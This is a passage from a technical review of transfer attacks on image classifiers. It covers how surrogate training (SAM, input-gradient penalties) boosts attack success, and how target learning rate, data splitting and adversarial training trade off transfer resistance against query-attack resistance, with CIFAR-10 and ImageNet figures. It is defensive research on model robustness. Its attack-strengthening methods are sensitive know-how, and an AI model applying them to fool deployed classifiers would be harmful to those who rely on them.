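Against the more robust target, SAM with JR more than doubles the standard surrogate's success, but a surrogate that copies the target's defense does much better. Zhang and colleagues report that SAM combined with one of the two input penalties gave the best surrogate against every target in this test. For the more robust target, that penalty must be IR, since SAM with JR does much worse than copying the defense.

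Input penalties may do well here because they bring the surrogate's gradients closer to those of adversarially trained models. IR raises the surrogate's gradient similarity to an adversarially trained VGG16 from 0.131 to 0.174, but barely changes its similarity to an ordinary one.

Both defenses are weak. A per-pixel budget of 4/255 allows a CIFAR-10 perturbation an L2 norm of up to about 0.87, 17 times the larger training budget. Miller and Vosoughi found that early stopping no longer helped once adversarial training had made both the surrogate and the target robust, so the gains against these defenses may not extend to stronger ones.

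On ImageNet, the evidence comes from transformer surrogates used to attack an adversarially trained network of the Inception-ResNet family, with perturbations of up to 16/255. When the attack used momentum and input resizing, adversarial examples made on a standard ViT-B/16 fooled the network 43.8% of the time, and those made on a ViT-B/16 trained with SAM fooled it 79.9% of the time. The two surrogates also differed in pretraining and augmentation, so SAM may not account for the whole increase.

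Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks on nine defenses and found that the best attack against one defense may not be the best against another. DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image before classification, was claimed to be highly robust to white-box attacks but proved vulnerable to some transfer attacks.

### Training the target to resist transfer

Like the attacker, the defender can choose how to train their own model. In 2025, Zimmer and Karame varied the target's learning rate as part of a wider search for ordinary hyperparameters that protect a network without a special defense. At low rates, the target had a rougher loss and lower gradient similarity, which they attribute to sharper minima in weight space. Gradient similarity is symmetric, so a network whose gradients differ from those of other networks should be both a poor surrogate and a hard target.

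An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a surrogate, and there a rough loss is a weakness. Zimmer and Karame use a lower limit on the length of a successful perturbation δ, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues:

‖δ‖ ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2κc²/‖g‖³

Here g is the target's input gradient, κ is the largest curvature of its loss around the image, and c is the rise in loss needed for a mistake. With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, the guaranteed minimum distance the attacker must move is 0.375 at a curvature of 0.5, but only 0.125 at a curvature of 1.5. A defender who lowers the learning rate to stop transfer attacks may therefore make query attacks easier.

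To test this, Zimmer and Karame ran a query attack alongside their transfer attack at 8/255, and varied the target's weight decay, momentum and batch size one at a time. The query attack, SquareAttack, tries random square-shaped changes and was limited to 500 queries. They also tested groups of networks that average their outputs, and searched 100 combinations of hyperparameters for a good compromise.

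| CIFAR-10 target | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, transfer attack | Accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| One network, learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| One network, learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| One network, best compromise | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| One network, JPEG compression of inputs | 85% | 35% | 30% |
| One network, adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |
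| Seven networks, each trained on all the data | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| Seven networks, each trained on a separate share | 86% | 63% | 41% |

The first three rows show the predicted conflict. The search found settings that improve on the default against both attacks, but they raise the error rate on clean images from 5% to 13%. Adversarial training is a much stronger defense at almost the same clean accuracy, but it takes up to 40 GPU hours per model, whereas the tuned settings needed fewer epochs than the default.

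The other hyperparameters had less effect on networks trained on all the data. Lowering weight decay or using very large batches brought accuracy under the transfer attack to about 27%, and changing momentum never brought it above 4%.

Splitting the training data had a larger effect than any single hyperparameter. At the default learning rate, accuracy under the transfer attack was 7% when the data was split into three separate shares, 45% with five and 63% with seven. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to sharper minima and greater differences between the networks. The small size of each share may matter more than the lack of overlap with the surrogate's data. Li and colleagues' attack still worked when the surrogate and target had no images in common but the target had 45,000 of its own, although their budget was twice as large.

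The defense is much less attractive on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but cut clean accuracy from 69% to 47% and accuracy under the query attack from 34% to 12%.

Low gradient similarity does not always protect a target. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a VGG16 trained with label smoothing had a similarity of only 0.014 to an ordinary ResNet-18, yet the ResNet-18's adversarial examples fooled the VGG16 72.3% of the time. With a surrogate trained using SAM and JR, the rate was 96.9%. Zimmer and Karame's surrogates all used default training, so their results don't show how well a low learning rate would protect a target from an attacker who trained surrogates the same way or used one of these stronger methods.
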